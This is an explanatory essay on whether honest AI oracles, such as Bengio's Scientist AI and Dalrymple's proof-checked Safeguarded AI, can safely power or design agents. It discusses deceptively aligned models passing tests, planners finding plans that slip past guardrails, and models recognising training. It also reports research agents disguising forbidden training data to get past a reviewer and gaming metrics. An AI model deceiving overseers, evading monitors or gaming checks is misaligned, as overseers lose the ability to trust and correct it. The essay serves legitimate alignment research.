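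Gwern then supposed that the oracle had a trace of bad intent and could make one choice unnoticed. For example, it might pick the database that is more often left insecure. Another commenter convincingly replied that if the random group leaves two acceptable answers, the optimiser can choose between them, but it can't choose which detail they differ in. The post's author agreed with this reply.

The point about passwords is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on bad intent. If 30% of the plans the judge accepts leave out the password, a random choice among them leaves it out 30% of the time. All these limits protect against rare errors that a long search would find, but not against mistakes that are common among accepted plans.

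### Why this is an outer failure

An optimised mistake here is a failure of outer alignment by the definitions used so far, because the system pursues exactly the objective in its code and that objective doesn't match what people want. It can look like evidence of a hidden goal, since the agent works persistently and skilfully towards something nobody wanted. The outer alignment label fits less neatly when the predictor is at fault. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the picture of the goal was correct, but the world model was wrong about which actions would lead there. Even then, the search minimised the *predicted* distance, as its code specified.

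Perfect predictions and a perfect judge would fix this failure, at least if the search had time to examine every plan. They wouldn't make a deceptive oracle honest or stop a heuristic with its own objective from determining which of many satisfactory plans the search compares.

The two failures also call for different tests. Tian and colleagues found theirs by carrying out the current plan after every round and noting when the results got worse. This works because a planner with no hidden objective makes the same errors whether or not it is being tested. A deceptively aligned oracle might behave well throughout such a test. Searching the network for hidden objectives, however, would find nothing wrong with the planner that drove into the wall.

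## How much do the formal results on Scientist AI guarantee?

If an oracle might behave well in every test and still be unsafe, developers need a reason to trust it other than test results. Yoshua Bengio looks for one in its training. He told 80,000 Hours that building honesty into an AI would also make it safe, and that this only requires changing the training objective and how the data is processed.

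*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out Bengio's plan, Scientist AI, in 2025 without any equations. It described a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions. People could use the system to speed up research, check the actions of other AIs, or help build stronger AIs more safely. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds definitions and proofs, but only for the component that answers questions, which they call the Predictor.

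### From sources to answers

An ordinary language model learns to imitate human text, including text by people who are boasting, lying or trying to stay alive. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to explain such text instead of imitating it. Before training, a program therefore rewrites every source as a statement that is definitely true or false, a step they call contextualisation. If a hospital newsletter claims that a new triage desk halved waiting times, the training data will record that the newsletter made this claim on a certain date. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis whose probability the Predictor has to estimate. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements go into the data as facts.

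The Predictor, Q, takes a context x and a statement y, and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior, P<sub>n</sub>. To define this, developers choose a prior, P<sub>0</sub>, over programs that describe how the world works, with shorter programs more probable. They then update it on the *n* records in the dataset, D<sub>n</sub>:

P<sub>n</sub>(y | x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y | x, D<sub>n</sub>).

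In the hospital example, suppose we start with a 50% probability that the desk worked. The newsletter is biased towards good news, so it would print the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. Reading the claim there raises the probability to only 60%. If the claim came from a journal that would print it 50% of the time if true and 5% if false, the probability would rise to 91%. An imitator would learn to repeat the claim in either case.

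Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic dataset, so a neural network learns to approximate it. A second learned component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the system can average its answer over several sets of hypotheses. Whenever somebody has claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the hypotheses. This trains the Predictor to estimate facts even in subjects where the data contains only claims.

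The Predictor never acts. A hand-written scaffold decides what to ask and what to do with the answers, and a guardrail checks each answer before the scaffold releases it. Developers specify a harmful event, H, and the guardrail uses the Predictor to compare the chance of H if the scaffold releases the answer with the chance if it withholds it:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

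The guardrail withholds an answer if Δ is at least some threshold α, which makes it much stricter about rare harms than about harms that were already likely. Suppose α is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2% has a Δ of 0.70, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 60% has a Δ of 0.41, so the guardrail allows it.

### What training must not reward

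LawZero blames much of what goes wrong with current models on training them to please. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this training teaches them to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may favour one predictor over another because of what its answers would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' approval, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one that made the fewest errors. It also rules out rewarding the Predictor for good outcomes, such as fewer accidents. Developers can still train it to forecast the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answers. They can also record what happened after a release and train a later model on the records.

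The paper also defines this requirement mathematically, using a swap between possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, with the past left unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor exactly as it would treat that predictor's counterpart after the swap.

In a simple example from the paper, a marker moves one step left or right at a time along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the Predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range makes itself accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor gives. A predictor could steer the marker to +5 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move right whenever the marker is to the left of +5, and 25% whenever it is to the right. But if left and right are otherwise interchangeable, a consequence-invariant predictor that favours right at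 −3 must favour left equally at +3. Steering to +5 requires favouring right at both, which this predictor can't do. It could still steer the marker to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, but they don't require it of every predictor the process produces, because a half-trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. A predictor that steers towards +5 could therefore still arise by accident. They also concede that the requirement is hard to check by observing behaviour, and that they haven't fully worked out how its mathematical version relates to the informal one.

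### The safety theorem

The main theorem bounds the probability that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. Designers choose a threshold, A<sub>safe</sub>, for how much a whole deployment may raise the log odds of H compared with a system that never answers. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds by more than this threshold.

Now group all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have nearly the same training loss. Before training, the network's weights are random, and some share of the random networks in each band is dangerous. Let R<sub>shell</sub> be the largest such share in any band. Training may change the shares, so let C<sub>bad</sub> be the largest factor by which it multiplies the dangerous share of any band at any point. Then, after any number of training steps,

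P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

The proof starts from the dangerous share of each band, which is at most R<sub>shell</sub> before training. Training multiplies this share by at most C<sub>bad</sub>, so afterwards it is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>. The overall probability is a weighted average of the bands' shares, so it has the same upper bound. This holds even if training moves the predictor from high-loss bands to low-loss ones.

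If R<sub>shell</sub> is one in a trillion and C<sub>bad</sub> is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C<sub>bad</sub> is a trillion, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The theorem assumes only that C<sub>bad</sub> is finite, which could be true even of a training process that always produced a dangerous predictor. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on how small the two numbers are, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

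Abram Demski objected that earlier plans blocked particular routes to a learned optimiser, which doesn't show that one is unlikely. The theorem covers dangerous predictors however they arise, so it could answer this objection, but only if developers have good reason to think both numbers are small.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies must pass the guardrail. H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start, and harming each of them takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly judges safe. The Predictor must therefore make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of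 them is

0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

The paper presents this number only as an illustration and states that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The assumption matters a great deal, though, because the share of dangerous predictors depends far more on the number of independent causes than on the number of errors. If a single flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, causes all 10,000 errors and 1% of predictors have it, the dangerous share is 1%. If the harm takes three independent flaws, each as common as that one, the share is one in a million.

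An appendix to the paper makes the argument geometrically. A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. The loss roughly fixes the arrow's length but not its direction. If there are 10,000 questions, of which 100 matter for H, and every direction is equally likely, then on average 1% of the arrow's squared length lies in the 100 dimensions that matter. The chance that at least 2% does is at most about three in a billion. With 100,000 questions, of which 1,000 matter, that chance is at most about 10<sup>−85</sup>.

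Real networks don't make every pattern of error equally likely, so the appendix allows for several complications. It limits the dangerous share of a band after training to

exp(K<sub>train</sub> + K<sub>init</sub> + log N − dΨ).

| Term (notation simplified) | What it measures | What would make the limit weaker |
|---|---|---|
| dΨ | How rare the dangerous patterns of error are within the band | Dangerous errors that barely affect the loss |
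| log N | How many different patterns would cause the harm | Many separate ways to cause it |
| K<sub>init</sub> | How far random initial networks already favour those patterns | A starting point that tends to underestimate harm |
| K<sub>train</sub> | How far training concentrates on dangerous predictors | Features that training favours and dangerous predictors happen to share |

Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be far larger than the other terms combined, because it grows with the number of questions the Predictor can answer, while the others should depend mainly on the harm. They warn that dΨ can shrink sharply if dangerous errors are among those that training penalises least.

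Consequence-invariance is the reason given for expecting K<sub>train</sub>, and so C<sub>bad</sub>, to be small. Training has no signal indicating which predictors would cause H, so it can concentrate on them only through an accidental correlation. For example, training might favour networks that reuse one internal calculation for thousands of questions, because reuse is efficient, and those would also be the networks whose errors are correlated.

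This seems to be the weakest part of the case. Counting the coordinated errors that a learned optimiser inside the Predictor would produce doesn't show that such an optimiser is rare, because the errors would all have a single cause. In the chess network Leela, for example, one learned tendency towards caution produced thousands of mistakes, though nothing in training had rewarded them.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. They require training to include a significant share of questions about harm, which should expose many shared flaws. They also point out that the theorem counts dangerous predictors whether their errors come from a hidden optimiser or from ordinary mistakes. That is true, but it means R<sub>shell</sub> has to cover learned optimisers too. In the low-loss bands that matter most, R<sub>shell</sub> concerns random networks that happen to be excellent predictors. Almost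 no random network is one, so developers can't just generate random networks and count the dangerous ones.

### A simpler result, and what it needs

Readers who don't accept that C<sub>bad</sub> is small can use a simpler argument. With enough computing power, the Predictor should come arbitrarily close to the posterior. If the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor will eventually be safe there too. This argument doesn't rule out a dangerous Predictor partway through training.

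It also requires the posterior to be safe over a whole deployment, which doesn't follow from checking answers one at a time. Suppose α is 0.01 and the scaffold releases 1,000 answers, each raising the log odds of H by just under α. If the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of disaster becomes about 2%. Developers could limit the total risk for the deployment and divide that allowance among the answers, but the paper leaves the details to future work.

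Being close to the posterior doesn't make every answer reliable either. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor cautious if it rarely gives a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support. An overconfident predictor might, for instance, put the chance of harm below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare if the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it meets in use. But this doesn't guarantee that the few exceptions are unimportant.

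### What the authors leave out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The assumptions leave developers with a lot to do.

Nobody has yet written the program that rewrites the sources, and the paper specifies only what it must achieve. Everything else depends on this program. If it recorded the newsletter's claim as a fact, the Predictor would learn that the desk worked. Developers would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, because the paper says they shouldn't start with an existing language model, which would already have learned to imitate people from unprocessed text.

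The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people deliberately misusing an honest predictor. Developers also have to describe the harm they want to prevent. The authors write that a description that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they think their own can be imperfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

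Safety here also means safety according to the posterior. Suppose a new drug causes liver failure after ten years, and nothing in the data suggests this. An ideal reasoner with the same data would approve the drug, so a predictor that approved it would count as safe under the theorem. It is reasonable to separate dishonesty from ignorance in this way, since no training method can supply missing facts, but an honest mistake would harm a patient just as badly as a dishonest one.

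### The agent is still missing

Bengio and colleagues say that designing an agent is beyond the scope of their paper and that their safety guarantee doesn't extend to agents built on the Predictor. This is the most important omission for a plan to build an agent from an oracle. LawZero says its researchers are now working on such agents.

The guarantee does not automatically carry over when a planning loop is added to the Predictor. The safety argument relies on dangerous errors being rare and on training not selecting for them. But a search for high-scoring plans favours these errors, because a harmful plan can win only if the guardrail fails to detect the harm. A long search is likely to find plans that get past the guardrail, just as it finds plans that fool a judge, and it will choose such a plan if the harm also makes the plan score well. So even a Predictor that is honest about every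 plan it considers may misjudge the ones the search selects.

Such an agent also needs a goal. The guardrail can reject plans but doesn't identify the best of those that remain, so programmers have to supply a judge to do that. Any flaw in that judge is an outer alignment problem, which honest predictions don't solve.

An oracle can also withhold an answer more safely than an agent can do nothing. If the hospital's program dispatches ambulances, rejecting every order could kill someone. The authors note that an agent would need a cautious default, but it may be hard to decide what counts as cautious when every option carries some risk.

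Some people will object that a competitive AI has to explore, use tools and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do this. It can search a database or run a simulation for the Predictor, but only to answer the current question more accurately, and the results become part of the question's context. Any learned component that chooses tools should be judged by whether its choices improve accuracy, not by whether they change the world. But the theorem no longer applies if developers train the Predictor on feedback from its own actions. Many of today's agents are trained this way, so LawZero will have to show that its alternative can compete without it.

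The scaffold could also take its proposals from an existing, untrusted agent, with Scientist AI as the guardrail. This may be the easiest way to use the Predictor soon. But the agent could look for harmful actions that the guardrail would approve, and the theorem gives no protection against that.

### Is the predictor really not an agent?

Much of the forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* was about whether the paper distinguishes too sharply between agents and other systems. One commenter pointed out that a network trained to rate chess moves becomes a player, without any change to the network itself, as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves.

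Another participant replied that how likely a system is to be a powerful agent is a matter of degree and depends on its training. In this view, the most likely case is a system trained for years to raise a company's share price, taking many actions every second. A language model trained by reinforcement learning on short tasks is much less likely to be a powerful agent, and a system scored directly on its answers, not on what they cause, is the least likely. The participant accepted that an agent could still arise by accident in this last case, but thought it much less likely.

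The commenter agreed that the scale matters and that the proposals would probably reduce agency, but expected the protections to fail once the AI had superhuman abilities. A model that has learned to predict deceptive agents might apply the same reasoning to itself. People might also easily build an agent from an oracle by accident, whenever its answers consistently affect the world.

A third person asked whether non-agentic training would need more computing power to reach the same ability. If so, and if more computing power makes agents more likely to emerge, some of the benefit could disappear. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be, and finding out would probably require experiments.

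Someone else argued that acting on an oracle's advice in any way turns the oracle into an agent. The reply was that a dangerous agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it will choose different outputs if people try to prevent those effects. An oracle gives the answer that best meets its standard of truth, whatever people plan to do with it. This distinction is useful and close to what consequence-invariance is meant to secure, but it applies to the oracle, not to a program that asks the oracle about millions of plans and carries out the best one.

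### Other objections

Bengio's team's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that its training objective has only one best solution, so more computing power should bring the AI closer to it. The commenter who objected to the sharp line replied that several models of the world might fit the data equally well, and that a very capable AI could choose between them for its own purposes. The later paper has a good answer in principle. The posterior weighs all of the models, so it should report uncertainty where they disagree. A network that only approximates the posterior can still deviate from it, and the theorem is supposed to show that dangerous deviations are unlikely.

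*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that an AI could learn what causes what without acting. If hospitals with more nurses have shorter waits, the nurses may be the reason, or richer hospitals may have both more nurses and better equipment that shortens waits. Without experiments or assumptions, more data of this kind won't show which explanation is right. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author thought that an AI relying on these would only be indexing human knowledge.

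That goes too far, because the training data would include the results of past experiments. The objection is stronger for new questions, where an honest Predictor would remain uncertain until someone ran an experiment. A planner that needed to know the effect of hiring nurses would then have to wait or take a risk.

Another objection is that the Predictor might know something and not report it. Getting a model to reveal what it knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Explainer's hypotheses are meant to help, because people can read them and the Predictor has to give them consistent probabilities. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie, so people could trust it when it was confident. The 2026 paper is more guarded. It acknowledges that the network could have beliefs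 it can't express in words, and that an optimiser in its weights might produce reasonable explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It again relies on the theorem to argue that this is unlikely.

They also consider whether the posterior could come to favour a malicious explanation of the data, such as Christiano's beings in another universe. They reply that a posterior that gave such beings substantial probability would also predict the harm they intended, so the guardrail would become stricter. This reply depends on the designers' description of H covering that harm. The system would also become less useful if the guardrail began to withhold harmless answers.

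### Evidence so far

The paper contains no experiments with a working Predictor, but it suggests ways to test the argument. Researchers could train many networks, group them by loss, and look for dangerous ones within each group. Finding many would show that R<sub>shell</sub> isn't small, but finding none wouldn't prove that it is. Researchers could also check whether anything that training responds to, such as the size of the gradients, helps to identify the dangerous networks. If it did, training might favour those networks by accident.

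Researchers could run a cheaper experiment by training an existing language model further on rewritten data with the new objective, then comparing its honesty and reasoning with the original model's. The new model wouldn't be a real Scientist AI because of its earlier training, but the comparison could show whether the approach helps. Researchers could also test whether a model distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x", and whether it gives the same probability when they rephrase or translate a statement.

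In the experiment described on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances only in training, so a model might be able to recognise that it is in training by detecting the disturbance. This is relevant to deceptive alignment, but the experiment doesn't test whether the Scientist AI method works.

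In November 2026, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI would start as a guardrail for systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went to great lengths to get past a scorer that didn't exist, so we should expect some of the agents that Scientist AI monitors to look for its mistakes.

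## Can the oracle design the agent, and can people check the design?

An honest oracle could instead design the agent and then have no further role, as Byrnes and Karnofsky suggested. This avoids a planning loop that queries the oracle millions of times, but much then depends on one answer, which may be a long technical document about a machine more capable than its readers.

OpenAI made the best-known commitment to a plan of this kind in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that the company would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and gave itself four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after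 announcing it. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. He then joined Anthropic, which has produced much of the recent evidence on whether AI can do this work.

### Why checking might be enough

The optimistic case is that people can check a design they could never have produced. For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. The equations for how a fluid flows can be extremely hard to solve, but a program can put a proposed solution into them and measure how closely it satisfies them.

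In the discussion under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, one participant argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can also find good ones, even if they are rare. Picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of information if one in 100 is good, and about 33 bits if one in ten billion is, which isn't hopelessly more. Another objected that a person might need ten hours to judge each plan. At that rate, even if one plan in 100 million were good, finding one by sampling would take over 100,000 years.

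The first participant answered that people can give feedback before any plan succeeds. They can say which of two failed plans is better, train a network to imitate these comparisons, and use the network to guide the search. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way. The participant guessed that real problems would need between 1,000 and 100,000 bits of feedback, and saw no fundamental obstacle to getting them.

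That is a good answer to the worry about time. However, the search now selects plans using a learned imitation of human judgment, and it will find plans that the imitation overrates. This is a problem even if the person being imitated can recognise a good plan after ten hours of thought.

### An agent inside the plan

John, the sceptic in the dialogue, thinks that plans themselves are dangerous. He argues that most possible plans for curing cancer fail, that most of those that would work involve acquiring resources and power, and that most ways of doing that are bad for people. His reason is that pursuing a goal is a fairly simple idea, while human values take a great many bits to describe. A list of workable plans would therefore be dangerous even if the oracle that printed it had no goals of its own.

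Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it is clearly wrong about chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Ngo guessed that it was also wrong about proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, which supports his guess. Ngo asked what makes curing cancer different, and whether the first AI able to do it would have to be much of an agent.

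Several people answered that chess and mathematics are isolated from the rest of the world. Programmers can limit a chess program to legal moves and define winning exactly, but nobody can list the permitted moves in medical research. This explains why some tasks are safer than others but, as Ngo pointed out, it doesn't show where the danger begins.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more specific reason to expect an agent in the plan. Suppose a research project involves 20 experiments in a row, each with ten possible results. A plan that covered every case in advance would have 10<sup>20</sup> endings, and its author would have to work out what to conclude from results that never occur. It is far shorter to write "run this reasoner, and let it respond to what it finds". Soares therefore expected an oracle to give one of four responses to a hard enough request:

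1. It finds no plan.
2. It runs out of time or memory.
3. It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner.
4. It asks for a stream of observations and returns one action at a time, which people can't interpret.

The first two cases are useless. In the third, people have to align the reasoner, and in the fourth they have to align the oracle, which has effectively become an agent.

Others doubted that plans grow so quickly, and used chess as a test case. They asked whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then world champion. One participant looked for an opening with the most predictable replies, but the game had only about a 20% chance of still following the script after six moves, and a typical game lasts about 30 moves. But a book can also teach general principles, and nobody could say how good the best possible book would be. Soares agreed that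 plans can often be shortened without including a full reasoner, and that enough fast trial and error might even cure cancer.

The third response gives developers who want an agent what they asked for, but it is hard for them to tell which goal the reasoner in the blueprint will pursue. If the blueprint describes a hand-written search, they can at least read the search and see where it gets its objective. If it is a recipe for training a network, they can understand every line and still not know which goal the network will pursue, because networks with many different goals can get the same training score. A blueprint may also combine the two, with a readable search that depends on a heuristic nobody can read.

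Soares also doubted that an oracle would give developers a design that people could read. Designing a mind with clean, separate parts seems harder than growing a messy one, so messy AIs would probably become dangerous before an oracle could describe a clean one. Someone suggested that a moderately capable AI might find a clean design simply because few people had looked for one, but then doubted this.

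### Checking a design against a formal model

David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed the strongest answer to these worries, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022. Developers would use AI to help write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and the conditions that any safe plan must meet. People would review both. A powerful and possibly hostile AI would then supply a plan or a trained controller, which developers would use only if the AI also supplied a valid proof that it meets the conditions in the model.

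Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof. Suppose a pump has a setting, x, between 0 and 1, and in the model, the chance of a stall is x − x². The developers want a proof that this chance never exceeds 30%. For settings between a and b, the chance is at most b − a². Applying this rule to the whole range gives a useless limit of 100%. But if the checker cuts the range into 20 equal pieces, the limit for every piece is 30% or less, which completes the proof.

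A clever AI can suggest better places to cut, with long pieces near the ends and short ones in the middle, so that the checker needs only ten. If a hostile AI suggests bad places, the checker may take longer or stop without an answer, but no set of cuts can make a false statement pass. For example, the checker will never accept a limit of 20%, because the chance of a stall in the model is 25% at a setting of 0.5. The AI's help matters because realistic problems are much bigger. With 100 settings instead of one, cutting each range into 20 would produce 20<sup>100</sup> pieces.

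This improves on the learned heuristics described earlier, which could determine which of many satisfactory plans a search compared. A hostile AI can still choose among the plans that meet the conditions, so this removes that influence only if the conditions rule out every harmful plan.

Dalrymple's remedy is to ask only questions with a single right answer, as he described in July 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. To get a design for a protective mask, for example, people would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape, until only one design can be best. The AI must prove that its answer is that design, so it can't hide a message in the design and can choose only whether to answer. Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

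The safety conditions can be cruder than a full account of human values. For instance, a rule that keeps the volume below 80 decibels is enough to protect people's hearing at a concert, without anyone having to define good music. Dalrymple originally wanted conditions that would prevent a catastrophe for a limited period while people looked for something better.

The same method can apply to a trained controller. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes certificates, mathematical objects that are much easier to check than to find. A standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until a system settles. Suppose a heating controller halves the gap between the actual and desired temperatures every minute. The square of the gap then falls by three quarters each minute. If people can show that this holds for every possible gap, they have proved that the room will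 approach the desired temperature, without simulating the future. The controller may be a neural network, and another network may have found the function.

### How good does the model have to be?

The proof covers only the model, so if the model leaves out a way for the pump to stall, a dangerous setting can be proved safe. Dalrymple accepts this, but says the model can give a range of probabilities where people are unsure, and a plan must then be safe across the whole range. He also argues that scientific theories tend to be simple even when engineering designs are too complicated to understand, so people could check the assumptions behind a proof even if they could never follow the proof itself.

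A critic with years of experience in quantum chemistry thought this badly underestimated the work. Simulations can't reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and modelling a cube one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processors. Dalrymple replied in the 2026 interview that a model only has to support proofs of statements such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", and doesn't have to produce forecasts. That helps when a rough limit is enough, but not when a design depends on an effect that the model can't describe.

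Computers raise a similar problem. Someone asked whether the model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in the machines the AI could reach. A supporter suggested rejecting any action that *might* exploit one. But a stricter rule leaves fewer useful actions. Another sceptic found it implausible that anyone could prove a robot factory safe this way.

A search for a plan that satisfies the conditions can also exploit any mistake in them, much as a long search finds the flaws in a judge. Soares raised this objection and noted that finding such a plan might itself amount to building and aligning a very capable AI. He still thought it would be valuable to have a statement whose proof would settle the matter. The advantage over a learned judge is that people can read the assumptions and correct them, though they have to notice what is missing. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes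 over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions.

### What became of the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave Dalrymple £59 million to pursue the idea through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

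ARIA has since changed the programme twice. It first cancelled an £18 million strand to develop the machine learning the plan needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI progress was likely to supply those abilities anyway, and that he had expected to select no team for the main award. ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects that control physical systems and shifted its applied work towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

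This is a sensible place to start. An earlier American military programme produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter, but writing the proofs by hand took enormous effort. The work is still far from checking a general agent's design. In July 2026 Dalrymple said that the tools for modelling the physical world were still all theory, though on schedule to be useful by the end of 2027.

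He also said the original strategy would have needed to be ready by now. It assumed that every developer with enough computing power would agree to use a safe method, and he no longer thinks governments will arrange such an agreement. Ammann, who has replaced him as director, likewise writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She lists as an open question how much useful help the programme can get from AI that isn't reasonably aligned. The answer affects how useful the programme is, but not whether the checker is correct.

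Dalrymple, who invented the plan and now advises the programme, has become much more optimistic about alignment. He thinks the most efficient way for AIs to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, and that this makes it much easier to train them to be good. His evidence comes largely from long conversations with models, and he admits he can't pass it on to anyone else, so he is relying on the kind of judgment his plan was meant to make unnecessary.

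### What a proof can settle

Outside alignment, machines can already check AI's work in research mathematics. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can calculate the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. In the standard mathematical model, about n√(log n) operations are enough for n data points, and no method can use fewer. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that the result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. A mathematician who doubts the result needs to read the definitions and the final statement, but can ignore how the AI found the argument.

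Nobody can yet do this for the claim that an agent shares our goals, because nobody knows how to write that claim in a form a program could check. Other claims that matter for a design lie between these two.

| Claim | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A method computes the Fourier transform in a given number of steps | The whole proof | Whether the definitions are the usual ones |
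| A firewall admits only authorised connections | The code, against a written rule | Whether the rule covers the attacks that matter |
| A controller keeps a power grid stable | The controller, against a model of the grid | Whether the real grid behaves like the model |
| An agent shares our goals | Nothing yet | What the claim means and whether it is true |

### AI that does alignment research

Developers can still measure behaviour where they have no proof. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method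 got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the models trained were small (2 to 7 billion parameters).

Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and multiplied the results to score an agent, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with flattery the lowest, exploiting flawed goals the highest, and deception at 82%. On all ten failures the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

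Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could test around 150 methods and the researchers couldn't test any. The agents also cost far less, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for a researcher.

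A smaller experiment comes closer to this section's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released model, closed 72%. So an AI can do a substantial part of the measurable work of aligning a slightly stronger successor.

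The word "measurable" is important because a deceptively aligned model could pass the deception benchmarks and keep its goal. These benchmarks test whether a model will state something it knows to be false under pressure. The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an "objective benchmark" decided whether a fix worked. The revised version calls the benchmarks "pre-specified", which is more accurate because people still chose what to measure.

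A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 cases an agent had only resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, though, and people can miss even poorly hidden cheating. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that an AI worker had spent part of its time gaming the metric.

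An earlier project studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which is closer to the core of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu, Leike and colleagues had nine agents search for methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using weak supervision instead of correct answers, in 800 hours of combined work and for about $18,000. But the experimenters could calculate the 97% figure only because they had the correct answers, which developers who rely on an oracle's design for a stronger agent won't have.

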